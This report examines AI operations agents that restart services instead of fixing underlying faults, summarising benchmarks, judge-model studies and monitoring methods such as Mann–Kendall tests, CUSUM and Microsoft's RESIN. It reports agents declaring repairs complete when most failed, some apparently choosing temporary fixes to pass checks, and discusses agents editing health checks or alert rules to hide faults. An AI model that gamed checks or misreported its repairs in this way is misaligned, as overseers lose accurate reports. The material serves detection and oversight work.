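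On the twelve tasks with more than one fault, agents made part of the repair in 595 trials. They declared the repair complete in 549 of these, but only 15 of the 595 passed. Among the eight models with five reasoning levels, the pass rate rose only from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the cost per trial more than doubled. Fu and colleagues write that "the agents still declare once the alarm is quiet".

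On eleven of the twelve tasks that allowed a comparison, agents that stopped within two minutes of their last correct action passed more often than those that kept working for five minutes or more. Some of the slower agents spoiled their own repairs, for instance by raising a correctly set limit on database connections above its safe maximum. These agents needed to watch the system under load without changing it further.

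In a separate experiment, the researchers altered one task so that no repair would last. A process outside the agent's reach restored the database fault about once a second. One agent configuration reported the fault resolved in 11 of 17 runs and unresolved in the other 6. Each false report followed a test write that had succeeded just before the fault returned. In 17 runs of the normal task, the same configuration repaired the fault every time and reported it correctly. The false reports were therefore honest mistakes. An agent that checks a leaking service three minutes after a restart makes the same mistake, but it would have to wait 36 hours instead of one second to discover it.

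That delay also limits what Incident-Arena's verifier could catch. A restart exposes repairs made only to a program's running state, because it erases them, but it makes a memory leak look better because it frees the leaked memory. During the 180 seconds of graded traffic, the leak in the running example would add about 3 MiB to memory, too little to show up in any measure of errors or response times. To fail an agent that merely restarted the pod, the verifier would have to check directly that the leaking code was gone.

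The task closest to the running example is a lock leak in the chat application, presumably code that takes exclusive access to something and fails to release it. Agents restored normal service in 141 of 150 trials, but 70 of those then failed the safety gate. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all 15 of its trials, and Muse Spark 1.3 passed none of its 18. The published results don't show how many of the 70 had only restarted the service.

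### Whether agents mean to leave temporary repairs

An agent may leave a temporary repair because it thinks the job is done, or because it knows that a temporary repair will pass the checks. Fu and colleagues asked four AI models to read the trials and judge whether the agent had set out to pass the checks instead of making the intended repair. They give deliberately choosing a temporary recovery over a durable fix as an example of this behaviour, but they don't report separately how often it happened.

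All four judges scored 2,272 of the trials. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 found no clear cases of the wider behaviour, Gemini 3.8 Flash found it in 1.0% of trials, and GPT-6 Astra in 3.2%. They disagreed more about milder cases. Opus 5 rated 15% of trials as at least suspicious, while Astra rated 68% that way. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.12 to 0.67 between pairs of judges. Fu and colleagues say these results don't establish which judge is more accurate.

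Even Astra's rate of 3.2%, applied to all 3,000 trials, would give fewer than 100 deliberate cases, compared with 782 repairs that didn't last. The judges' ratings therefore suggest that most temporary repairs were not deliberate. But the ratings were based only on what the agents wrote and did, so the 3.2% is a rough estimate from one strict judge. It may leave out agents that gave no sign of their intentions and include others that had no such intention.

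### Right diagnoses and wrong repairs

Some agents identify the fault and then choose an action that does nothing about it. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) collected 302 incidents covering eight types of fault from Online Boutique, a demonstration web shop. A model reads each incident's logs, events and metrics, identifies the faulty service and the type of fault, and picks a repair. An answer key lists the valid plans for each incident.

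The best models used retrieval, meaning they looked up related material before answering, and named the right service more than 90% of the time. When they identified both the service and the type of fault correctly, they still chose an invalid plan in 39.5% to 62.0% of cases. Without retrieval, the figure was 59.1% to 75.3%.

Qi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a DNS fault that prevents one service from looking up the network address of another it needs. A model may recognize the fault and still propose restarting the first service, which leaves the lookup broken. The answer key counts that restart as invalid and accepts only a repair of the lookup.

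These rates overstate how often the models misunderstood the repair. The researchers also tested a fixed table that listed one action for each type of fault, and gave it the true service and fault type every time. Its plans were valid in only 59.9% of cases, because plans also had to match the answer key on details such as which route or configuration to restore. The best model did about as well, at 60.5%. So some invalid plans were the right kind of repair with a wrong or missing detail, and some of the others would not have masked a fault.

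The answer key also fails to account for leaks. It accepts a higher memory limit as a fix for memory pressure, which is a proper repair if the limit was too low but only delays the next alert if the program is leaking. An agent that followed the key could therefore get full marks for a change that hides a leak for longer.

An agent may give a correct diagnosis without enough evidence for it. Cloud-OpsBench asks agents for the root cause of 754 recorded Kubernetes failures. Fu and colleagues report that root-cause accuracy on this benchmark was 0.76, but the rate of "evidence closure", which presumably measures whether the agent had gathered enough evidence for its answer, was only 0.38. They take this as a sign that diagnoses are often ungrounded.

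An agent can make a good guess of "memory leak" from the shape of the leaking pod's memory graph alone, and that answer could earn full marks on a test that asks only for the cause. But a developer needs the evidence in the heap to fix the leak, and the restart destroys it.

### An engineer's experience with Claude

Benchmarks leave out the people who work with the agents. Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, gives a detailed account of working with one in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk from March 2026. He helps keep Claude running and uses it to investigate its own outages. He says Claude can't yet take over the on-call job, and he points to his team's continued hiring as evidence.

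Palcuie rates Claude as superhuman at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, one of Anthropic's models began returning server errors. Claude traced them to a bug in image processing, then noticed that every failing request it had pulled contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending such requests, and they belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 created in the same period, most of which had never been used. Claude concluded that the real problem was fraud. Palcuie, an experienced engineer, says he would have reported the bug to the team responsible and stopped there.

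Claude did much worse at separating cause from effect. Anthropic's servers keep a cache of intermediate results so that they don't have to process the same text again. When the cache fails, the servers have much more to do, and a graph shows requests roughly doubling just as errors appear. Palcuie says that every time Claude looks at this graph, it diagnoses a shortage of capacity and recommends adding servers. New colleagues tend to believe this explanation. He has corrected Claude six or seven times. He says a written note about the cache helps with that failure, but Claude then makes mistakes in other situations.

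More servers might well ease the symptoms while the cache stayed broken. That would be symptom masking caused by a plausible misreading of a graph, without any reward for speed. Palcuie has also seen Claude settle too quickly on a single root cause when it drafts postmortems. His team now tells it to mark anything it is unsure of, and doesn't treat the document as official until a person has resolved those points. He also warns against feeding unchecked postmortems back into the model.

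Anthropic's *Claude on call* gives a more favourable example from the company's testing system. An engineer learned one evening that about 44 tests on a new service had stopped running, and Claude found that they had disappeared when someone switched on a feature that morning. The page also promotes a kit for setting up a similar agent, so the example is probably flattering.

Palcuie is more worried about the engineers. Companies have traditionally had the same small team answer alerts and improve the system, so that people who are tired of a recurring alert will fix its cause. If an agent answers the alerts, he says, "you don't get the pain anymore". But he hopes agents will handle routine mitigations and leave people free to prevent whole classes of incident. Which happens will probably depend on whether anyone assigns the freed time to prevention, and he offers no measurements either way.

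### Lack of skill, flawed tests or learned behaviour

An agent may restart a service and leave the fault in place because it doesn't know how to do better, because a restart was good enough for the test, or because it learned in training that restarts are rewarded. Each cause needs a different remedy. A lack of skill will probably go away as models improve, but better models could get better at exploiting a bad reward.

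Lack of skill explains a large part of the results. Pass rates in Incident-Arena varied by more than a factor of two between models that faced the same tasks and the same verifier. In SREGym's failing-disk problem, no agent suggested examining the disk, and all of them blamed the application's error handling. Agents that diagnosed the fault correctly repaired the system more often, by 25 to 46 percentage points. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a test on live PostgreSQL databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios and the best automated method 17.9%. One skill agents lack is checking their own work, which may be why longer reasoning helped them so little in Incident-Arena.

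Flawed tests best explain the restarts in STRATUS. Clark and colleagues later ran STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 on SREGym, this time with a verifier that looked for the fault. STRATUS mitigated 83% of the 34 problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench, and it most often changed the system by editing settings, not by restarting deployments. The model, the environment and the verifier had all changed since the first study, so it is unclear which of them made the difference. The result is still evidence against STRATUS having a built-in preference for restarts.

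The evidence for learned behaviour is the weakest. Chen and colleagues used off-the-shelf models without further training, so the restarts in STRATUS did not come from rewarding that agent for fast recovery. The models in the later tests are harder to judge because their makers train them partly on programming tasks that end when an automatic check passes. That training could teach a model to stop as soon as a check succeeds, and Countdown-Code showed that small models can pick up a related habit. But an agent that had never received such a reward might also stop too early because it didn't know what else to check.

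Telling these apart would require training copies of one model with different rewards and giving them all the same persistent faults. These benchmarks instead compare finished models whose training differs in many undisclosed ways. Clark and colleagues say their next step is to turn SREGym into a training environment for reinforcement learning, which would make such an experiment possible. It would also make the verifier the source of the reward, so agents would get no reward for fixing faults that the verifier failed to detect.

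Neither the benchmarks nor the practitioners' accounts report a measured case of drift in a deployed agent. The benchmarks are poorly suited to finding one. Incident-Arena, for example, builds a new cluster for every trial, so an agent can't build up a history of restarts that worked. Palcuie draws on about a year of trial and error at Anthropic, but the mistake he describes stayed the same from one incident to the next, and he doesn't count how often Claude proposed each kind of repair. The case for drift therefore rests on how the rewards work and on experiments in other settings.

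## Detecting the fault behind repeated restarts

A company that has run an operations agent for months has a long record of the same service being restarted, which the benchmarks lack. The obvious check for a leak, fitting a line through a month of memory use, can miss one in this record. The pod in the running example leaks 64 MiB an hour, but the line is almost flat because the pod is restarted every 36 hours.

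### Why a month of readings looks flat

Memory climbs by 2.25 GiB, drops at the restart and climbs again, so the chart is a row of identical sawteeth. Suppose there are *N* of them, each lasting *T* hours and rising at a rate *s*. The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of time and memory divided by the variance of time. Memory depends only on the position within a tooth, so the covariance is *sT*²/12 however many teeth there are. The variance of time is (*NT*)²/12, which grows with the length of the chart. The fitted slope is therefore

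(*sT*² / 12) / ((*NT*)² / 12) = *s* / *N*²

Over *N* = 20 restarts, a leak of *s* = 64 MiB an hour appears as a slope of *s*/*N*², or 0.16 MiB an hour. If the chart starts halfway between two restarts, the slope is −*s*/(2*N*²), or −0.08 MiB an hour, and memory use seems to be falling.

The remedy is to cut the series at every restart and fit each lifetime of the process separately. Each of the 20 fits then gives a slope of 64 MiB an hour. This requires the start time of every process, though a sudden large drop in memory can mark a restart fairly well when the start time is missing.

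### Testing one lifetime for a trend

The Mann–Kendall test checks whether readings tend to rise or fall, without assuming that they follow a straight line. It compares every reading with every later one:

*S* = Σ sgn(*x*ⱼ − *x*ₖ), over all pairs with *j* > *k*

Here sgn is 1 if the later reading is higher, −1 if it is lower and 0 if they are equal. Without a trend, *S* should be close to zero. PNNL's *Mann-Kendall Test For Monotonic Trend*, a guide from a US government laboratory, gives the variance for *n* readings with no ties, and a standardized score for positive *S*:

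Var(*S*) = *n*(*n* − 1)(2*n* + 5) / 18

*Z* = (*S* − 1) / √Var(*S*)

With more than ten readings, a *Z* above about 1.64 indicates an upward trend at the 5% significance level. One lifetime of the pod gives 36 hourly readings, which form 630 pairs. The later reading is higher in every pair, so *S* is 630. With 36 readings the variance of *S* is 5,390, so *Z* is about 8.6.

The test doesn't measure how fast memory grows, so researchers usually pair it with Sen's slope, the median of (*x*ⱼ − *x*ₖ)/(*j* − *k*) over all pairs of readings. A few odd readings barely affect the slope, which here is 64 MiB an hour.

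The test fails when applied to the whole month, for the same reason the fitted line does. The monthly figures below include a correction for equal readings.

| Readings tested | Slope of fitted line | *S* | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime, 36 hours | 64 MiB an hour | 630 | 8.6 |
| A month that starts just after a restart | 0.16 MiB an hour | 12,600 | 2.0 |
| A month that starts halfway between restarts | −0.08 MiB an hour | −360 | −0.1 |

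Real readings are noisier, and noise is a bigger problem when lifetimes are short. *Re-evaluation of the Power of the Mann-Kendall Test for Detecting Monotonic Trends* (2020) showed in simulations that the test misses more real trends when the series is short, the slope small or the noise large. As a rough rule, if the noise is independent between readings with standard deviation σ, the test detects a trend across *n* readings 95% of the time once the slope exceeds 12.5σ/*n*^1.5 per reading. With hourly readings and a σ of 200 MiB, that threshold is about 12 MiB an hour for a 36-hour lifetime and 21 MiB an hour for a 24-hour one.

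A team that releases every day would therefore usually miss a leak of 10 MiB an hour, because the leak would take more than nine days to trigger the alert and no process runs that long. But the team can add up *S* and its variance over many process lifetimes. With thirty lifetimes of 24 hours, it can detect leaks as small as about 4 MiB an hour.

### Rising memory without a leak

Adding up lifetimes also magnifies any harmless pattern they share. Many services load code and fill caches after they start, so their memory rises for some hours and then levels off. If it rises for 12 hours and then only fluctuates for 24, *S* is about 354 and *Z* about 4.8, even without a leak. A team can discard the first hours of each lifetime, but that doesn't help if a cache takes two days to fill and the agent restarts the pod after a day and a half. The team can settle the question by giving a single pod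 an 8 GiB limit and leaving it running. A cache with a size limit will level off, while the leak will reach 8 GiB after 112 hours.

Daily traffic causes a similar error. A 36-hour lifetime that begins at 3 a.m. and ends at 3 p.m. the next day starts when traffic is low and ends when it is high, so memory may rise with the load even without a leak. Comparing readings taken 24 hours apart removes most of this effect, though a 36-hour lifetime provides only 12 such comparisons.

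A less obvious problem is that the test assumes independent readings, but each memory reading usually resembles the one before it (autocorrelation). Yue, Pilon and colleagues (2002), in *The influence of autocorrelation on the ability to detect trend*, generated series with no trend and found that false alarms became more common as the correlation between neighbouring readings rose. Using longer series, of up to 150 readings, made little difference. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.8 raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 50%.

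Analysts often "pre-whiten" a series by subtracting *r* times the previous reading from each reading, where *r* is the correlation between neighbouring readings. This removes most of the false alarms, but it also weakens the trend from a steady leak, because a leak makes neighbouring readings alike too. For the example's 36 readings, *r* is about 0.94, so pre-whitening would shrink a slope of 64 MiB an hour to about 4. Yue and colleagues advise removing the trend first and then estimating the correlation from what is left. They also tried enlarging the variance of *S* to allow for the correlation, but false alarms remained well above 5% with both 20 and 50 readings, a range that includes the example's 36.

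Machida, Andrzejak and colleagues (2013), in *On the Effectiveness of Mann-Kendall Test for Detection of Software Aging*, tried the Mann-Kendall test on leaks they had planted. Their program repeatedly allocated and freed blocks of memory, but failed to free 0%, 0.5% or 1% of them. They took a reading about every nine seconds for 5,000 seconds. When they tested only the latest 40 readings, they got many false alarms and missed many real leaks. Testing all the readings so far worked better, but took about 2,000 seconds to become reliable and still gave false alarms under heavy load. They concluded that the test alone is "in general unreliable".

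The choice of measure mattered as much as the amount of data. The machine's free memory showed a trend almost all the time, whether or not there was a leak. The program's own memory was far more useful, especially the part of its heap in use. *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (Santos, Andrade and Natella, 2025) reports on four web applications written by a language model and run under load for 50 hours. Memory use rose in all four, with p-values near zero, but the readings covered the whole operating system, which weakens the evidence that the applications leaked. The increase of about 1.5 GB during one application's run needs an explanation, but the cause may not be a leak in the application.

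*A Comprehensive Study on Software Aging across Android Versions and Vendors* (2020) accepts a trend only if the Mann–Kendall test and two of three others agree. This guards against the quirks of any one test, but a filling cache would probably pass them all.

A better check is to compare the program with a version of itself that doesn't leak. Matias, Andrzejak and colleagues (2014), in *A Systematic Differential Analysis for Fast and Robust Detection of Software Aging*, point out that a healthy program's heap can grow even under constant load, so they measure how far a new version departs from the last stable one. Of the seven techniques they tried, one of the two best was the cumulative sum. It expresses each reading as *z*, the number of standard deviations above the old version's mean, and adds up the excess:

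*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − 0.5)

The alarm goes off when *C* passes 4.77. If the old version's memory was flat with a standard deviation of 200 MiB, the example leak would push *C* past that level after seven hours, 29 hours before the usual alert. In the researchers' tests, the best technique for each scenario took at most 16 minutes to detect the leak under constant load and about an hour under varying load, with leaks as rare as one block in a thousand. But the method works only if the old version doesn't have the leak. If the agent has been restarting the service for a year, every recent version has the leak, so comparing them won't reveal it.

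### The timing of restarts

Restart times provide evidence even when nobody has kept the memory readings, but a team first has to recognize which incidents belong together. It can group them by a fault fingerprint, a set of details that should stay the same each time a particular fault occurs, such as the service, the resource that ran short and, if known, the code that allocated the memory. Including the pod's name would put each of the month's 20 alerts in its own group, because every replacement pod gets a new name. Including the release number would split the group at each release. Using the service alone would mix the leak with the month's ten other incidents. A fingerprint made only of symptoms can also join different faults that look alike, so a large group is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a common cause.

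The next check is how regular the intervals are, measured by the coefficient of variation, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. If the pod's last five lifetimes were 34, 37, 36, 35 and 38 hours, the mean is 36, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the coefficient is 0.04. Crashes that occur at random at a constant rate have a coefficient close to 1 over a long record. Three such intervals would have a coefficient below 0.1 less than 1% of the time, and five would have one about once in 7,000 times. With lifetimes of about 36 hours, a steady leak can therefore be distinguished from random crashes within a week.

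Scheduled events, such as a nightly restart or a batch job that crashes the service every Sunday, also cause restarts at regular intervals. A change in load can distinguish them from a leak. If traffic doubles for a week, the nightly restart still comes at night, but the leak causes restarts twice as often, still about 13 million requests apart. When traffic varies, it's therefore better to count requests between restarts than hours. If the hours stay constant while the requests vary, the program may be leaking on a timer, and a developer can start by checking its background tasks.

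Some leaks don't leave a regular pattern. If only a rare kind of request triggers the leak, the intervals between restarts can be as irregular as those between random crashes. If the team releases daily, the intervals match the release schedule, and the team can tell only that the leak takes longer than 24 hours to trigger the alert. Restarts can also go unrecorded, because replacing a pod leaves no restart count and Kubernetes by default deletes its event records after an hour. The team needs its own permanent log of when each process started and why the previous one ended.

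### Finding what fills the memory

In a language with a garbage collector, raw memory readings include objects that the program no longer uses but the collector hasn't yet cleared. A reading taken just after a full collection excludes these objects and so tracks a leak much more closely. Raw readings can even miss a leak entirely, because a Java program may take its whole heap from the operating system early and keep it. Memory use then looks flat in Kubernetes while reachable objects pile up inside the heap. Many language runtimes can log the reading after each collection with almost no overhead. However, full collections may be hours apart, and forcing one can pause the service. Readings taken after collection also exclude memory outside the heap, such as buffers allocated by a library written in C.

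To find out which objects are accumulating, an engineer can compare two heap snapshots taken without a restart in between. Between hour 12 and hour 24, the example pod gains 768 MiB of leaked objects, which will probably make up most of the difference. But a full snapshot usually stops the program while it is being written. At 100 MB a second, a 3.25 GiB heap takes about 35 seconds, long enough for failed health checks to trigger a restart, which destroys the evidence. A full snapshot can also contain passwords and customer data, so the team has to restrict who can open it.

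Allocation sampling has less overhead. The profiler records the call stack, the chain of functions that led to an allocation, for about one allocation in every 512 KiB, and drops the record when the program frees the object. At 64 MiB an hour, the leak adds about 128 lasting records an hour, many of them probably with the same stack. A leak of 1 MiB an hour adds only two, which are easy to miss among the records of normal objects. The stack shows which code created an object, but not what still references it. In the payment service, it would point to the code that builds the cached objects, but the bug is the cache's missing limit.

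Once the restarts have pointed to a service, its developers can also search the source code for the fault. *LeakGuard* (2025) found 129 previously unknown leaks in real projects that commercial tools had already tested extensively, and the projects' developers confirmed all of them. *Finding Memory Leaks in C/C++ Programs via Neuro-Symbolic Augmented Static Analysis* (2026) also searches source code for leaks. *Automatically Detecting and Fixing Deadlocks in Go Code with GoDDAR* (Feio, Coelho and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for a related fault, in which some of a Go program's concurrent tasks wait forever while the rest carry on, and suggests a fix. Stuck tasks keep their memory, and Go's built-in detector reports a deadlock only when every task is stuck. These methods don't need a running service, so restarts can't hide faults from them, but static analysis has trouble with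 leaks such as the unlimited cache, where the program can still reach the memory.

### Microsoft's RESIN

*RESIN* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a service that Microsoft has run in Azure since late 2018 to detect memory leaks, diagnose them and limit their effects. The service covers the software that runs Azure's own machines, not customers' programs. It monitors millions of machines, more than 600 kinds of process and more than 800 categories of kernel memory, and analyses over 10 TB of readings a day.

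RESIN starts with the whole fleet, because a single process's memory use depends heavily on its workload, and workload differences tend to cancel out over many machines. A small monitor on each machine measures memory use every five minutes, and RESIN averages the readings by the hour. For each component, it counts how many machines have a process using at least 50 MB, at least 100 MB and so on, in 20 steps up to 50 GB. It then uses the first ten of the past 15 days as a baseline, and treats a count in the last five days as an anomaly if it exceeds the baseline mean by more than three standard deviations.

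A second stage finds the individual processes that are leaking. It looks for the longest recent period of growth and starts again after any abnormal jump or drop, so a restart begins a new period. Each process gets a severity score:

Score = Δ*U*/σ + *N*/*n* + Δ*T* + 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/μ))

Here Δ*U* is the growth in memory over the series, σ its normal spread, *N*/*n* the share of readings that rose, Δ*T* the length of the growth period in months, *U* the latest reading and μ the normal mean.

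Frequent restarts would weaken both stages. A leak that grows undisturbed for a month adds 1 to the score through Δ*T*, while the example pod never adds more than 0.05. In the fleet-wide stage, pods restarted at different times would spend about 56% of their lifetimes above 2 GiB, every month. RESIN would probably detect the leak when it first appeared, but after 15 days of restarts the baseline would include the high counts and the anomaly would disappear.

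When RESIN detects a suspected leak, it opens a ticket and starts recording heap allocations, normally on three machines. It takes a snapshot every half hour, keeps only the latest few, and saves them when the recent growth matches the process's usual pattern. That pattern was a steady climb in 63% of 51 real leaks, and steps or sudden spikes in others. The snapshots hold only call stacks, sizes and counts for memory still in use, which keeps them small. RESIN compares successive snapshots, removes stacks that also appear on healthy machines, and ranks the rest by size. In a test on eight recordings of one leak, removing those stacks improved the rank of the stack that caused the leak in seven.

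On two test machines, recording raised processor use by only about 0.2% and memory use by at most 0.53 MB in normal running, though processor use spiked to around 46% while a snapshot was being written. Half the recordings took no more than 61 minutes, and over 80% finished within ten hours. The example pod has 12 hours between its alert and its memory limit, so most recordings would finish in time if the agent delayed the restart. RESIN delays a restart when it is taking or planning to take a snapshot.

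From July 2020 to August 2021, RESIN opened 564 tickets. Developers marked 291 as resolved, and seven of those were false alarms. The researchers searched Azure's issue tracker and found four leaks that RESIN had missed or caught late. Both figures favor RESIN, because the false-alarm count leaves out the 273 tickets not marked as resolved, and the tracker search could find only leaks that somebody else had noticed. The diagnoses seem to have been useful, since developers used them to find the cause in 11 of 14 randomly chosen cases.

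One of those cases closely resembles the running example. A service had to be restarted every few days because its memory kept growing. The code freed only part of a list of certificates. This old bug surfaced when machines began to hold more certificates. After RESIN attached its report to the ticket, the developers fixed the bug within three hours.

In other cases, the faulty program leaked memory outside its own process. One program checked its settings every five seconds in a way that made the kernel allocate memory each time. The program's own memory use stayed low, so a chart of it would not have revealed the leak. Another program kept crashing, and each time it restarted, it added its firewall rules again without deleting the old ones. The rules filled the memory of a separate firewall process. An agent that kept restarting the crashing program would have made that leak worse.

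Between September 2020 and September 2021, the rate of unexpected restarts of customers' virtual machines caused by low memory fell by a factor of 41. It is unclear how much of this drop came from repairs, because RESIN also restarts leaking software automatically. Over about the same period, it restarted processes 27,039 times and rebooted machines 278,005 times, first moving any customers' virtual machines elsewhere.

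These automatic restarts also made the leaks less urgent to fix. Lou and colleagues, who built RESIN, report that developers resolved only 52% of tickets, partly because a leak that could have become severe looks low-risk once RESIN contains it. Developers then work on other tickets first. The true share of leaks fixed is probably higher, because some developers fixed leaks without updating the ticket. Even so, the restarts masked symptoms in a large production system, though no AI agent or reward for speed was involved.

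The RESIN paper reports that developers put off investigating leaks when they had no convincing clues, and that the share of resolved tickets rose as more tickets came with a diagnosis. For one leaking driver, RESIN was treating up to about 2,000 machines a day. As the repaired driver spread through the fleet, that number fell to a few a day, mostly machines where the update had failed.

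## Detecting a change in the agent's behaviour

A company learns little about its agent from finding a leak. An agent that used to look for causes can start restarting services instead, perhaps because it has a new model, a new prompt or a memory containing many successful restarts. Several kinds of monitoring can detect this change, and the simplest compares two sets of figures that most companies already have.

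### The gap between recovery times and service

If recovery times fall while users get worse service, the recovery times may no longer be a good guide to the agent's work.

The team converts each week's MTTR into a recovery score and the share of bad requests into a user score. Both scores are in standard deviations from the usual level, with improvements counted as positive. The gap *g* is the recovery score minus the user score. The team tracks it with the cumulative sum (CUSUM), a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 and that Matias and colleagues used on memory readings. Each week the team adds *g* minus an allowance *k* to the sum, resetting the sum to zero if it turns negative. An alarm goes off when the sum passes a threshold *h*.

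Suppose MTTR across a company's services is usually 60 minutes with a standard deviation of 10, and that 0.10% of requests are bad with a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points. The team sets *k* to 0.5 and *h* to 4. At the start of week 4, a new prompt makes the agent quicker to restart services.

| Week (illustrative) | MTTR | Bad requests | Recovery score | User score | Gap | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
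| 1 | 63 min | 0.11% | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 55 min | 0.09% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 58 min | 0.11% | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 52 min | 0.11% | 0.8 | −0.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 54 min | 0.12% | 0.6 | −1.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 50 min | 0.10% | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 49 min | 0.12% | 1.1 | −1.0 | 2.1 | 4.2 (alarm) |

Neither measure moves more than 1.1 standard deviations from its usual level, so a separate limit on each would not have raised an alarm. The sum also gives a rough date for the change. A standard rule takes the last time the sum was zero as the start of the change. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this rule to find where an attack begins inside a prompt. Here the sum was last zero in week 2, so the rule dates the change about a week too early.

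If the gap normally has a standard deviation of 1 and the weeks are independent, this alarm goes off by mistake about once in six years. Raising *h* to 5 reduces that to about once in 18 years, but a change of this size then takes about a week longer to detect. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off between false alarms and delay for language model monitoring in general. A leak as bad as the one in the running example would show up in that service's bad requests within days. The cumulative sum is more useful for small leaks, or for one bad service among many healthy ones.

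The agent must not be able to change the user-side data. Operations agents can often edit health checks, alert rules and logging settings, and a careless edit could close the gap without helping users. The verifier in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, treats the agent's code as potentially hostile. It runs the code under an account that can't write the reward file or read the expected answers, and it ends the agent's processes before computing the reward. An operations team can create a similar separation by sending test requests from a cloud account that the agent's credentials can't access. Even then, an agent that can limit traffic may turn customers away while the occasional test request still gets through.

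The gap can also open when the agent is not hiding faults. Outages may cause only a small part of all bad requests, in which case a real cut in MTTR hardly changes the user score. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, adds that the pipeline that collects the outcomes may have lost data, or the workload may have changed. She advises teams to find the cause before changing any threshold. Until then, teams can still use the metric for diagnosis, but they should not use it to decide which agent to accept.

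Jarmak also proposes freezing a sample of tasks, having experts judge the results without seeing the metric, and repeating the procedure for each new version of the agent. If the metric rises on these tasks while its agreement with the experts weakens, a change in workload can't be the reason. She has built a related check that compares scores with whether merged code survives for 30 days, but it has never run on live data.

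An alarm for changes in behaviour needs a baseline. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that learned answers from one another while some of the correct answers changed. Their monitor reduced the whole system's behaviour to one number and flagged values far from the average of a reference period. It kept flagging legitimate learning when the reference period was fixed, but most of those false alarms disappeared when the period was a moving window of the last 200 steps.

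The researchers then made one agent give a planted bad answer up to 75% of the time. The moving baseline caught the change when it took 10 steps. When the change was spread over 800 steps, the limits moved with the behaviour and mostly missed it, and the other agents' accuracy settled at a lower level. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this choice. Monthly prompt selection or a growing memory would change an operations agent slowly, so a fixed baseline is probably better here, as long as someone resets it only after working out why the figures moved.

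Alarm thresholds also need retuning when the agent's model changes. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers tuned alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A CUSUM rule detected scheduled drift in 6 of 18 conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold rule detected it in 11 and 16, but also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. This is a problem because a new model is one of the most likely reasons for an agent's behaviour to change.

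### The mix of actions

The gap doesn't show what the agent is doing differently, so a team should also track its actions. From the platform's audit log, the team can calculate the share of incidents the agent handles with a restart, the share of its actions that follow a tested hypothesis, and the share it has to repeat because the same fault returns. A hypothesis counts as tested if the agent wrote down a suspected cause and then ran a query that could have proved it wrong. For the leaking pod, it might suspect growing traffic and compare memory use with request counts. Three days is long enough to check whether the example leak recurs.

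All three shares depend on what kinds of incident the month brings. The team can adjust for this by holding the mix at its baseline. If *w*ᵢ is the share of incidents of type *i* in the baseline month and *r*ᵢ the agent's current restart rate for that type, then

adjusted restart share = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

| Month (illustrative) | Memory incidents | Restart rate | Other incidents | Restart rate | Raw share | Adjusted share |
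|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March (baseline) | 20 | 50% | 80 | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| April | 60 | 50% | 40 | 10% | 34% | 18% |
| May | 10 | 80% | 90 | 10% | 17% | 24% |

In April the raw share almost doubles, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. In May the agent restarts a far larger proportion of the services that run short of memory, but the raw share falls. However, May has only ten such incidents, and an agent that still restarted half of them on average would, by chance, restart eight or more in about one such month out of 18. The team can track the adjusted share over several months with a cumulative sum instead of reacting to one month.

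The adjustment can excuse the agent for incidents it caused. An agent that leaves leaks in place creates more memory incidents, and the formula counts them as a change in the workload. To prevent this, the team should count each fault once, at its first alert, and count repeats only in the recurrence share. The team should also take the incident's type from the alert, because the agent could label a leak as a traffic spike.

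A steady mix of actions is weak evidence that an agent's behaviour hasn't changed. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but now approves them for different reasons. An operations agent could likewise keep its restart share at 18% while restarting more leaking services and fewer that a restart would fix. The agent can also come to test hypotheses only as a routine, running a query and then restarting the service whatever the result.

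A correct hypothesis doesn't guarantee a repair. Tian and colleagues describe two SRE-Marathon runs with the same fault, a bad image tag that called for a rollback. In one run, Keep-agent identified the service and rolled it back three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered. In the other, Claude Code also identified the service but first tried two configuration changes that had no effect and a patch the platform rejected.

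### Random assignment

Before-and-after figures can't fully separate a change in the agent from a change in everything around it. Random assignment can. A random draw sends each new fault either to the usual agent or to a comparison group, which may be human engineers or a version of the agent that isn't allowed to restart anything. The team then counts how many faults return within, say, 30 days. If the two recurrence rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level takes about

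*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

faults in each group, where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². To tell 60% recurrence from 30%, *n* is 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.09, or about 40. To tell 45% from 30%, it is about 160.

The month's 20 leak alerts count as one fault in this calculation because they come from the same bug. With ten other incidents a month, the example service would need more than seven months to produce 80 faults, plus 30 days to see whether the last ones return. A company with hundreds of faults a month could finish in a few weeks. All the alerts from one fault also have to go to the same group. Otherwise, an engineer who fixed the leak would improve the agent's record too, and the agent's restarts would destroy the evidence the engineer needed.

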